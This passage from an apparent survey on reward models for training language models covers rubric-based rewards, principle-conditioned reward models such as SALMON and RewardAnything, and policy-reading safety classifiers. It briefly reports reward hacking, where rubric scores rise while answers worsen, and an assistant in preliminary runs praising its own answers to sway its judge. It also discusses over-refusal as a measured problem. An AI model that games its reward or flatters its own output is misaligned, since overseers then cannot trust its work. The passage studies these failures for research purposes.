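OpenAI's researchers based their propositions on a policy. Other methods infer criteria from labelled comparisons, much as Inverse Constitutional AI does, and use those criteria to guide a judge.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, describe a method first released as Auto-Rubric. For each comparison, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the labeller's choice. A judge then applies the criteria to the same two answers. If its choice differs from the labeller's, the language model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The surviving criteria go into a pool, and a selection algorithm picks a varied subset by giving little credit to any criterion close in meaning to those already chosen. After 70 comparisons, further comparisons added almost nothing. The method produced about 60 criteria,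 which it organised under five headings.

An 8-billion-parameter judge using these criteria scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a test of general reward-model quality. A reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million comparisons, scored 78.2%. But the judge already scored 74.4% without any criteria, and the test used a majority vote over ten judgments per item, so the result does not mean that 70 comparisons can replace 26 million. With a weaker judge of similar size, the criteria raised the score only from 43.8% to 45.4%. Inverse Constitutional AI did nearly as well with the first judge, averaging 84.5% over four benchmarks, compared with 84.6% for these criteria.

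The criteria came from general conversations, so results in other domains test whether they transfer. On RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, a 32-billion-parameter judge improved by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics and 2.1 on code. In one programming case, a general criterion about following requirements helped the judge detect that a function returned the wrong type. On safety, the judge gained 2.0 points on prompts that a model should refuse but lost 0.07 on those it should answer. Xie and colleagues conclude that subtle safety cases may need their own criteria.

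However, the evidence on safety is mixed, because the same judge gained 10.3 points on the safety portion of RewardBench2 and 4.0 points on the hardest of the RM-Bench safety prompts that call for an answer. The five headings cover accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness and fidelity to context, and none concerns harm. Criteria like these may make a judge more careful in general, but they do not specify what a developer's policy permits. A judge scoring compliance with the user's requirements could even mark down a refusal that is correct under the policy.

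*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a new rubric for each prompt. To create the training data, a language model is given a prompt with better and worse answers and writes two kinds of criteria. "Hard rules" restate explicit requirements in the prompt, such as a limit of fewer than two paragraphs, while "principles" describe broader qualities such as originality. The same language model then judges the answers using the rubric, and the researchers keep only the examples where its judgement matches the original preference. In the finished system, one part writes a rubric from the prompt and another applies it. The system averaged 70.1% across ten tests, compared with 57.7% for the same underlying model without this training.

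It scored 68.3% on medical conversations, up from 51.8%, but that version had been trained on rubrics from scientific fields, and the OpenRubrics sources include a medical dataset. The gain is evidence that specialised training helps, but weak evidence of transfer to a new domain.

A more basic limitation for a developer with its own policy is that OpenRubrics takes its hard rules from the user's request and gives its rubric writer only the prompt. Unless the prompt contains the policy, the rubric writer will tend to produce the same rubric for the tutoring company and the film studio, so the accuracy ceiling on fixed reward models applies to OpenRubrics too.

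### What a sum of checks misses

A weighted sum lets success on one criterion make up for failure on another. In a medical example from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a reminder to stay hydrated can score as highly as the correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care, although the reminder is far easier to produce. To measure the effect, the researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases. Mentioning a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training on such a reward can raise rubric scores while the answers get worse.

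This makes it hard to give one rule in a written policy priority over the rest. If 22 lesser rules each carry a weight of 1, the top rule needs a weight above 22 to always outweigh them together. In OpenAI's formula, no weight guarantees priority, because the helpfulness score has no upper limit. In the hateful post example, a version with a helpfulness score of 4.6 would total 2.1 and score higher than the plain refusal.

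One remedy is to require an answer to meet several criteria at once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria by stage of a medical consultation and gives credit for a stage only if the answer meets all of them. This recovered about a third of the lost quality without changing the wording of the criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, gives a penalty score to a whole dimension of behaviour when the agent breaks a non-negotiable rule within it. These designs suit policies with absolute prohibitions.

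Strict requirements also magnify grading errors. If a grader is 94% accurate on each of eight criteria and its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 61% of the time. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that strict gates did worse than a plain sum, scoring 54.6 against 56.7 on a medical benchmark. The medical grouping method may avoid some of this problem because its grader gives one verdict per group instead of separate verdicts for the program to multiply.

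Lv and colleagues propose a softer way to score criteria that depend on one another. An answer shouldn't get full credit for citing evidence if its facts are wrong, and a missing medical disclaimer matters only if the answer gives medical advice. Their method gives a criterion less credit the less likely its precondition is to hold. Suppose the grader gives a 90% probability that an answer uses evidence well but only a 10% probability that its facts are sound. If a strong dependency keeps 20% of the credit when the precondition fails, the adjusted value is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. The method raised the score on the medical benchmark to 62.9.

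Giving criteria equal weights doesn't guarantee that they have equal influence on the total score. If a grader typically gives 0.95 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.05 to those that don't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another criterion, the first has 4.5 times as much effect on the total. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) rescaled the scores so that every criterion had the same effect. This reduced the share of answer sets ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though they used the true labels to do the rescaling. Part of the reason is that when a grader's scores for a criterion are close together, stretching the differences between them also magnifies the grader's errors. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how much any single criterion could separate two answers.

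Criteria can also contradict one another. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that wrote new criteria during training and produced exact copies of two existing ones with the sign reversed. Each pair cancelled out in the sum but still increased the divisor, which shrank the score differences due to the remaining criteria. Conflicts in a real policy are usually less obvious. The tutoring company might want honest accounts of history and no graphic violence. If the two rules have equal weight, a truthful but gory account of a battle gets the same score as a mild but misleading one, even if the company prefers one of them.

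Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) address such ties in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* with a statistical model that uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate a single underlying quality. It scored 1.7 points higher than the standard method across four sets of tasks. But the model relies on the assumption that meeting any criterion indicates higher overall quality, which is doubtful when two rules conflict.

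The criteria don't cover every fault. In the medical experiments, responses lost no points for recommending an unnecessary high-risk test, because no criterion forbade it. Criteria can also be too literal. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "improve my Spanish". A rubric that ignores the context rewards lists of beginner vocabulary, even if the user is well past that stage. The paper's rubric writers therefore restate what the user wants and why before they write any criteria.

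Mu and colleagues concede that their method is harder to apply to subjective work such as essays. Writing a rule against slang is much easier than writing one for coherence. Their system leaves such qualities to the helpfulness model, which learns them from labelled comparisons.

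## Reward models that read the guiding principle as input

Rule-based rewards need someone to break the policy into separate checks and fit a weight to each. A policy-conditioned reward model takes the text itself. Its score changes from r(x, y), which depends on the prompt x and the answer y, to

r(p, x, y)

where p is a written principle or policy. For the duel scene, such a model could score the graphic version 2 and the offstage version 0 when p is the film studio's policy, and reverse the scores when p is the tutoring company's. This removes the accuracy ceiling on fixed reward models.

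If the reward model has learned to apply principles in general, a developer that changes its policy can edit the principle p and keep the same reward model, though the language model still needs further training. However, the reward model may score general quality without using p, or misapply a principle unlike those it was trained on.

### SALMON and principles against bad habits

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an early reward model of this kind in *SALMON*. They had a language model write two answers to each of about 9,800 prompts and then judge them under one principle at a time. For each principle, they recorded how strongly the model favoured one answer, averaging over both orders of presentation. They also wrote a negative version of every principle. For concision, the positive version calls for an efficient answer and the negative version for one that avoids the question.

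Each training example combined a prompt, its two answers and a random selection of principles, some of them negated. The principle with the largest preference gap determined the label. For example, if concision favours answer A by 0.5 and honesty favours answer B by 2.0, the label is B. If the honesty principle is negated, the label becomes A, although the prompt and answers are the same. A reward model that ignores the principles cannot fit both labels. However, because a single principle determines each label, the model doesn't learn from this data to weigh several moderate considerations against one strong one.

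The resulting assistant, Dromedary-2, used no newly collected human preference labels, but its reward model first trained on 160,000 existing human comparisons from Anthropic and 160,000 from another public dataset. The paper lists Dromedary-2 as using no human preference annotations, which is true only of new labels.

During reinforcement learning, the program drew three principles at random for each prompt. In preliminary runs, the assistant gave high-level advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers and added unwanted lessons, such as extra examples after solving a mathematics problem. Sun and colleagues wrote a new principle to discourage each habit and kept the same reward model. If the reward model had not taken principles as input, they would have needed new comparisons to retrain it.

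To test the remedy for self-praise, they took pairs of answers compared for helpfulness and added a sentence, evidently to the worse answer in each pair, that called the answer helpful, accurate and safe.

| Principles given to the reward model | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with self-praise added |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain reward model) | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Safety | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 17.3% |
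| Against comments on its own answer | 69.8% | 89.8% |

The new principle clearly changed the scores. But 89.8% is 20 points higher than the same model's accuracy on the original pairs, so the model was probably detecting the added sentence, which marked the worse answer, rather than judging helpfulness better. The 15.0% and 17.3% are more worrying. Under ordinary principles, self-praise misled the principle-reading model far more often than the plain one, perhaps because the added sentence praised the answer for the qualities the principles named. A developer can write a principle against this bias only after noticing it.

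The evidence that principles steered the trained model is weaker. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model under helpful, honest or harmless principles. On a multiple-choice test, each version gained two or three percentage points on its target quality (one or two questions out of about 60). The helpful and harmless versions also fell from 88% to 77% on a miscellaneous set of questions. In another experiment, the researchers tried to reduce over-refusal in Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat by removing the safety principles. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, rose from 6.88 to 6.95, but MT-Bench doesn't measure refusals.

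### Misjudging the context and misjudging the answer

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical argument for supplying the principle to the reward model. The paper uses "context" to mean anything that settles an ambiguous comparison, such as a criterion, a description of the user's situation or a user profile. Human annotators agree on only about 65% of ordinary comparisons, partly because they fill in the missing context differently.

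Let Δ be the true difference between two answers' scores in the correct context c. Let D(c) be the reward model's estimate of that difference in the correct context, and D(c′) its estimate in the context c′ that the system assumes. Then

|Δ − D(c′)| ≤ |Δ − D(c)| + |D(c) − D(c′)|

The left side is the total error. On the right, the first term is the error in judging the answers when the context is correct, and the second is the effect of assuming the wrong context. In the duel example, suppose the request came from the tutoring company and the true difference is −2 in favour of the offstage version. The reward model estimates −1.5 under the tutoring company's policy and +2 under the studio's. If the system wrongly assumes the studio, misjudging the answers contributes 0.5 and misjudging the context contributes 3.5.

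A developer with a written policy can supply the context and remove the second term. The remaining task is easier when the context is more specific. At one extreme, a context that names the preferred answer makes judging trivial, but whoever writes it must already know the answer. A small reward model fine-tuned by Pitis and colleagues chose correctly 98.5% of the time when it had a one-sentence criterion for the prompt, 96.2% with a description of the user's situation and 80.3% with a single profile that covered every prompt. A written policy is more like the profile, since one document has to cover all requests.

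Their main contribution was a dataset in which changing the criterion always reverses the preference. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo wrote the prompts, each with two answers and two criteria that favour different answers. One prompt calls for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer is preferred if the criterion is nutritional and historical fact, and the second if it is economic impact. Without a criterion, every model scored about 50%.

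That control matters because many tests lack it. On Preference Bench, an older benchmark, the same small model scored 89.4% without context and 91.5% with it before fine-tuning. A model could therefore do well there without using the context at all. On the reversal data, its accuracy rose from 51.0% without criteria to 86.7% with them, and fine-tuning raised it to 98.5%. Fine-tuning also helped on data that other researchers had built from varied system prompts, but accuracy there rose from 67.9% to only 78.7%.

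In a harsher test, models were instructed to rate bad answers higher. On Preference Bench, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 still chose the normally preferred answer 86.5% of the time, while the fine-tuned reward model did so only 29.3% of the time. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the fine-tuned model chose the normally preferred answer 51.8% of the time, down from 77.2% without the instruction. A complete reversal would have given about 23%, so the instruction produced roughly half of the intended change. This is a concern for any developer whose policy reverses a common preference, as the film studio's does for violence.

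### RewardAnything and its benchmark

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) directly tested a reward model on principles that were not used in its training. They wrote 200 principles in five categories: content, logic, tone, style and structure. One favours clear language without jargon, and another favours an encouraging tone. They trained on 150 and kept the other 50 for a benchmark called RABench.

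For each combination of principle and prompt, ten language models wrote answers and were told to follow the principle. Four models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then judged the answers, scoring each from 1 to 5 and ranking them. An algorithm searched the four rankings for the longest sequence of answers whose order enough judges supported, for example three of the four. It then added the remaining answers at the end, in the order given by the judge whose ranking supplied the sequence. The lower part of the consensus ranking can therefore reflect one judge's opinion.

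Two people checked each ranking, and they gave the same verdict in 89% of cases. The researchers kept only the rankings that both accepted, which left 1,002, equivalent to 31,806 pairs. Accepting a finished ranking is an easier standard to meet than independently producing the same one, because a person may accept any order that looks reasonable. The training data, about 4,000 lists or 173,000 pairs, came from the same procedure with different prompts and no human check.

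RewardAnything began as Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. It receives the principle, the prompt and the list of answers, writes its reasoning, then scores and ranks the answers. Ranking ten answers with this listwise approach takes one call to the model, whereas comparing them in pairs takes up to 45.

Yu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. For each list of answers, the model wrote 20 different evaluations, and the algorithm reinforced those whose reward was above the group's average. Format counted for 15% of the reward and accuracy for 85%. The accuracy part gave partial credit for nearly correct scores and penalised more serious ranking errors more heavily. If the true scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two answers is penalised more than swapping the last two.

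On the 50 unseen principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5% with no special training, DeepSeek-V3 80.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.8%. All three helped label the benchmark, which may have inflated their scores. Three fixed reward models scored 63.0%, 64.8% and 71.4%. The practical gain is mainly lower cost, since a small model nearly matched a leading general-purpose model of 2025 on this task.

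A model that ignores the principle can only guess on the pineapple data, but the best fixed reward model scores 71.4% on RABench. General quality seems to predict much of the RABench ranking, probably because all ten writers were trying to follow the principle and the stronger ones usually succeeded. RewardAnything's 10.5-point lead over the best fixed model is therefore a better guide to the value of reading the principle than its lead over chance.

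### What the ablations separate

Yu and colleagues also ran ablations, in which they removed or replaced one component at a time and measured accuracy on RABench.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| No reward for format | 78.5% |
| Credit for exact matches only | 78.2% |
| No written reasoning when scoring | 73.9% |
| Training on pairs instead of lists | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
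| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Supervised imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 62.3% |

The starting model could already apply unfamiliar principles to some extent. Training it without stated principles made it a worse judge by about four points. But that version received no principles during the test either, so the comparison does not isolate what principles contribute during training. No test covered a model trained without principles but given them when scoring. Such a test would show how much of the skill in applying principles comes from training and how much from the starting model's ability to follow instructions.

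Supervised imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the labelled judgements, left it nine points worse than before training. Yu and colleagues suggest that the imitation model memorised the training cases, while reinforcement learning taught a skill that transferred. The city navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues showed a similar contrast. Another possible cause is that the labels contain only scores and rankings, so the imitation model may have learned to answer without reasoning first. Turning off reasoning in the finished model lowered its score by eight points, so this could explain part of the 19.6-point gap, but probably not all of it.

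Supervised training can work with other data. Pitis and colleagues improved their reward model by supervised fine-tuning, as did Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA in *RLBFF*. Each training example in *RLBFF* has one answer, one principle and a yes-or-no label for whether the answer meets the principle. A language model extracted 1,414 distinct principles from feedback written by more than 7,000 people. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no", so the model needs to generate only one token (a unit of text). This takes less than a tenth of a second, while the generative reward models in the comparison took over ten seconds.

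Wang and colleagues also checked whether training on many principles harms performance on one. They tested their model with the principle fixed at "accuracy of information" and compared it with a model trained only on helpfulness. The model trained on many principles scored 81.9% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.9% for the other model, and 70.9% on JudgeBench, compared with 71.4%. Both tests mostly concern correctness. A developer with one stable principle would lose little by using a model trained on many.

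### How different the unseen principles were

The 50 test principles in RABench come from the same hand-written pool as the 150 training principles and fall into the same five categories. The same four models labelled both sets. A reward model trained on principles about gentle humour and clear structure was then tested on others about tone and organisation. This does test new wording and new combinations, but the shift is mild compared with moving from a writing guide to a content policy. Content policies contain definitions, thresholds and exceptions, and some of them reverse ordinary preferences.

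The model's standing instructions also limit how far it follows a principle. They put the principle above general preferences but rule out endorsing harmful content, and they define the top score as perfect adherence plus "excellent quality". The model would therefore judge responses against this built-in standard as well as the film studio's policy.

In one published example, the principle calls for gentle teasing, and the user wants the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. RewardAnything gave 5 to a joke that ended in a mild warning, 4 to a playful refusal with legal alternatives, 2 to an answer that opened playfully and then listed tools for the theft, and 1 to a serious refusal. Its own ranking contradicted these scores by putting the serious refusal third and the theft answer last. The theft answer's higher score is defensible under a principle about humour alone, but few developers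 would want to train on it.

Wang and colleagues provide an independent check with PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs on which all three human annotators agreed. It covers seven properties, including clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. RewardAnything scored 73.5%. A Bradley–Terry reward model that was not given the principles scored 89.5%, and NVIDIA's fast principle-reading model scored 91.6%.

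The comparison favours the Bradley–Terry model, which had about 70 billion parameters against RewardAnything's 8 billion and was trained on data from the same collection as the benchmark. RewardAnything also had to choose correctly with the answers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. Still, the result suggests that accuracy on RABench may not carry over to human labels on other data. The 89.5% score also shows that PrincipleBench, like Preference Bench, rarely requires a model to read the principle, because clear and accurate answers are usually preferred regardless of the principle.

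The same study also found that Yu and colleagues had averaged RewardAnything's RM-Bench score over samples instead of over the four domains. Correcting this lowers the score from 86.4%, the best in their comparison, to 83.1%, slightly below the 83.9% of a rival with 32 billion parameters. The study also found that, on JudgeBench, RewardAnything was right 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. In reinforcement learning, an effect of that size could reward an answer for its position in the list.

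### Priorities within a principle and a test on safety

Even with a familiar subject, a reward model's accuracy depends on how the principle handles conflicts between criteria. Yu and colleagues varied the wording on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where short correct answers compete with longer, better-formatted wrong ones. RewardAnything scored 82.5% with a principle that mentioned only accuracy, 81.6% when accuracy came first and length broke ties, and notably less when the two had equal importance. Stating only that answers should be accurate and detailed worked worse than the vague principle "Good responses are preferred." Adding explicit rules for conflicts worked best. The tutoring company would probably benefit from specifying whether honesty or the ban on graphic violence takes priority in a history lesson.

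Yu and colleagues then used the reward model to train Qwen3-8B under a safety principle from outside their pool of 200. The principle combined several goals and ranked them by priority. The model should refuse harmful requests, avoid refusing safe ones, and, when it does refuse, do so gently and offer alternatives. Training used 2,000 prompts and no preference labels. For comparison, they trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the same prompts against Skywork, a fixed reward model that scores high on the safety part of RM-Bench.

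They evaluated both models on XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The model trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original model or the Skywork version. It kept a high refusal rate on unsafe prompts and turned more of those refusals into constructive replies. GPT-4.1 also rated its general writing above that of the other two.

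This experiment is the closest the study comes to a developer's real use, and the direction of the results is encouraging. But Skywork never received the principle, so nothing directed it to favour gentle refusals. A more informative comparison would have given the same principle to untrained Qwen3-8B or GPT-4.1 and used that model's scores as rewards. Without that comparison, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of RewardAnything's training from the benefit of writing down the goal. The principle also matches what most people already want from a chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether the reward model can follow a principle that conflicts with common preferences.

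### Principles that the reward model writes itself

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes a 27-billion-parameter reward model that writes its own principles instead of being given them. It reads the prompt and the answers, decides what principles to judge them by, then critiques and scores each answer. Reinforcement learning rewards the whole process with +1 if the best answer gets the top score and −1 otherwise.

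An initial experiment showed that better principles can make a model's judgments more accurate. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 76.1% on a set of hard chat comparisons without principles and 75.9% with principles it had written itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to the correct choice, accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma-2-27B, a weaker model, scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered set. The filter requires the correct answer, so it cannot be used when scoring new cases.

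After training, the DeepSeek model averaged 69.9% across several benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that did not write principles. Adding up the scores from 32 attempts raised the average to 71.0%. Each attempt can produce different principles, so the total combines several views of what makes a good answer. Using a second model to discard poor attempts raised the average to 72.8%.

This combination does not tailor the reward model to a developer's own policy, because the training labels come from general preference data and the principles come from the prompt and the answers. As with OpenRubrics, the tutoring company and the studio would tend to get the same standard, and more attempts would only bring the score closer to a general idea of quality. Liu and colleagues give a formula that takes the principles as an input, but the trained system generates its own.

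*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, concludes that criteria have to change with the task. It cites a proof by Gupta and colleagues that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true reward that the criteria fail to predict at all. But the proof doesn't show that a given developer's true reward is one of these. A written policy already determines much of what the developer wants, and the more pressing risk is that criteria the reward model writes itself will depart from that policy.

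*RubricBench* (2026) supports that concern. It provides 1,147 deliberately difficult pairs with criteria written by people. Leading models often failed to produce valid criteria of their own and gave too much weight to minor details at the expense of the main requirements. A developer that supplies its own policy only needs its reward model to apply a good standard, which is a separate skill from writing one.

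### Tests of larger shifts in 2026

*ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria fixed and changes the tasks much more. It collected 17 criteria from an AI agent's attempts at 38 mostly tabular data-science competitions, added two more, and applied them unchanged to 54 harder competitions that included images, audio and molecules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the agent's work by these criteria without special training as a reward model, and it could run code to check the agent's claims. The criteria remained useful on the harder tasks, and letting the judge adapt them improved results further. These results are evidence of generalisation to new prompts, but not to unseen policies. They also suggest that a strong general-purpose model may not need RewardAnything's kind of training to apply unfamiliar criteria.

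Other studies change the standard and keep the answers the same. Their reward models infer the standard from example preferences, not from a stated principle. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reverses the example preferences, leaves every prompt and answer unchanged, and counts how often the model's choice flips. It includes only cases where the reversal clearly implies the opposite choice. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses moral dilemmas written by people to measure how much the model's choices change. If the researchers flip 30% of the examples, the model should follow the flipped preference on about 30% of new pairs.

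A developer could apply the same method to written policies by taking pairs like the two duel scenes, swapping the tutoring company's policy for the studio's, and counting how often the model's preferred answer changes. The developer would also need pairs on which the two policies agree, to check that the preferred answer stays the same when it should.

A reward model can make the correct choice for the wrong reason, for instance by preferring the offstage duel because it is shorter. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a probe that gives a judge two answers and a single criterion, and tells it to ignore everything else. The judge must cite evidence from each answer and may declare a tie. If the criterion is graphic violence and neither scene contains any, the judge should declare a tie. A judge that still picks the shorter scene is using a criterion it wasn't given.

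## Reward models that read a safety policy as input

Safety policies, such as those in CoSApien, Zhang and colleagues' five-organisation benchmark, are usually longer than the principles in RewardAnything's benchmark. Developers first built models that read such policies to filter content. A filter and a reward model both take a policy and an answer as input, but reinforcement learning requires more of the score than filtering does.

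### Classifiers that apply a supplied policy

Llama Guard, which Meta first released in 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. Its prompt lists and describes harm categories, which a developer can edit. Google's ShieldGemma has a similar prompt. Both accept a new policy, but OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls them "prebaked" because they come with their own definitions of unsafe content. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that the Llama Guard models were trained and tested within one taxonomy, which had six categories at first and 13 later. Good results on those tests are therefore weak evidence of how the models would behave under the film studio's policy.

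Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained a classifier on a much wider range of rules, such as "Do not give discounts". They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies, which they paired with simulated conversations. GPT-4o labelled the conversations one rule at a time, whereas DynaGuard has the harder task of reading the whole policy and deciding whether the chatbot broke any part of it. The accompanying dataset, DynaBench, has a test set of 543 conversations, with rules that don't appear in the training set. The median test policy has 10 rules and the longest has 91.

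An experiment compared the effects of different training data on a 4-billion-parameter model. It measured performance with F1 scores, which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before this training, the model scored 0.410 on WildGuard, a standard safety test, and 0.267 on DynaBench. Training on conventional safety datasets raised these scores to 0.796 and 0.333. Training instead on DynaBench's varied rules, which include no conventional safety taxonomy, raised them to 0.680 and 0.754. Training on varied rules therefore improved ordinary safety judgements much more than conventional safety training improved judgements about new rules.

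OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning about the supplied policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model received several policies at once and had to label a text correctly under all of them. The table also gives F1 scores on two older moderation datasets.

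| Model | Correct under all policies | OpenAI moderation data (2022) | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b (the starting model) | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

A score of 46.3% is better than it sounds because the test is strict. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. It is more useful to compare the score with the starting model's. Training in how to apply policies added 14 points on the multi-policy test but less than three on each of the older datasets, where a general-purpose model already did well.

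According to the user guide, gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens (a few hundred words) is optimal. Adding more policies to the prompt reduces accuracy by a small but meaningful amount. OpenAI advises developers to avoid words like "generally" and to specify which rule takes precedence when rules conflict.

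*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on policies that don't follow this advice about length. Its benchmark pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies. The first contains independent rules, the second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third also uses invented concepts that the classifier has to learn from the policy text. A classifier must list every rule that the conversation breaks, and nearly correct answers earn partial credit. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard scored 56.8% on the first kind of policy, 12.1% on the second and 2.1% on the third. GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose model overall, scored 70.7%, 56.8% and 32.9%.

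The average policy also grew from 16 rules to 29 and then 33, so exceptions were not the only difficulty. When the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 65.3%, 64.7% and 27.2%. It could evidently apply an exception when given the relevant text, but still struggled with the invented concepts. DynaGuard scored only 17.1% on the simplest policies under the same one-rule procedure, despite its good results on DynaBench. The researchers argue that many DynaBench rules, such as a ban on emojis, test general instruction-following more than safety judgement.

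OpenAI acknowledges that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. Its classifier learned a 14-category policy from about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 with probabilities from a larger model, and it does not take the policy as input when it scores a text. On its developers' own benchmark, it reached an F1 of 0.890 on chatbot answers. The smaller and larger versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which had the policy in their prompts, reached 0.679 and 0.647.

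A benchmark probably favours a model built by the same developers. The lead was smaller on public sets of user requests, filtered to remove labels that conflicted with the policy, where the scores were 0.941 against 0.886 and 0.862. Both results support OpenAI's caveat, but only for a single fixed policy.

### Why a good filter may be a poor reward

A filter makes one decision about each text, so it matters only whether the text's score is above or below a threshold. Reinforcement learning also depends on differences between answers on the same side of the threshold. Suppose the tutoring company's model, early in training, writes eight versions of the duel that are all too violent for the policy. If a filter scores all eight near 0, training cannot favour the version that mentions some blood over the one that describes a severed arm. A graded score would reward the less violent version and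 could gradually lead the model to write an acceptable scene.

Classifiers that reason before they answer are especially prone to this bunching of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes one whose scores were almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases. The written reasoning is the likely cause, as it was with the extreme labels in Constitutional AI.

Ovalle and colleagues measured how this affects a filter by setting each classifier's threshold to limit how many safe answers it flagged. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard caught 31.0% of harmful answers when it could flag at most 5% of safe ones, and 63.7% when the limit was 10%. The catch rate roughly doubled because so many safe and harmful answers had nearly the same score. Iris Content Guard, which was trained to output graded scores, caught 93.2% and 97.5% at the same two limits.

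A classifier can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, giving probabilities that are too high or too low. This matters when a developer combines safety with another reward. In an invented example, the reward is the probability of being safe multiplied by a helpfulness score. The graphic duel has a helpfulness of 5 and a true probability of 0.6 of being acceptable to the tutoring company, so its reward should be 3.0. The offstage duel has a helpfulness of 4 and a probability of 0.95, so its reward is higher, at 3.8. If the classifier overstates the graphic duel's probability as 0.8, that duel's reward rises to 4.0 and exceeds the offstage duel's, even though the classifier still ranks the offstage duel as safer.

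*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine earlier filters on 12 benchmarks and found that they tended to be overconfident, with significant miscalibration on prompts designed to get around safety rules. Such miscalibration isn't inevitable. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a classifier trained only on labels had an average gap of 4.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, which a simple rescaling reduced to 1.5.

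One remedy is to train a classifier to give a severity score. *FlexGuard* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 100 and flags anything above 20, 40 or 60 for strict, moderate or loose enforcement, respectively. This works when two developers have the same concerns but different tolerances. With only one scale, however, a lower threshold tightens every category at once. The game developer wants to be lenient about blood and strict about sexual content, so it needs a score that depends on the text of the policy.

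### Training a configurable safety reward model

Jiang and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and Meta, designed the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM) for this purpose. It is based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Its input is a policy, written as a list of categories and descriptions, followed by a conversation and the chatbot's latest answer. The reward is calculated from the probabilities CSRM assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". This takes only one pass through the model because CSRM doesn't write out any reasoning.

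Most of the training conversations come from BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two publicly available safety datasets. Jiang and colleagues kept the conversations and varied the policies in two ways.

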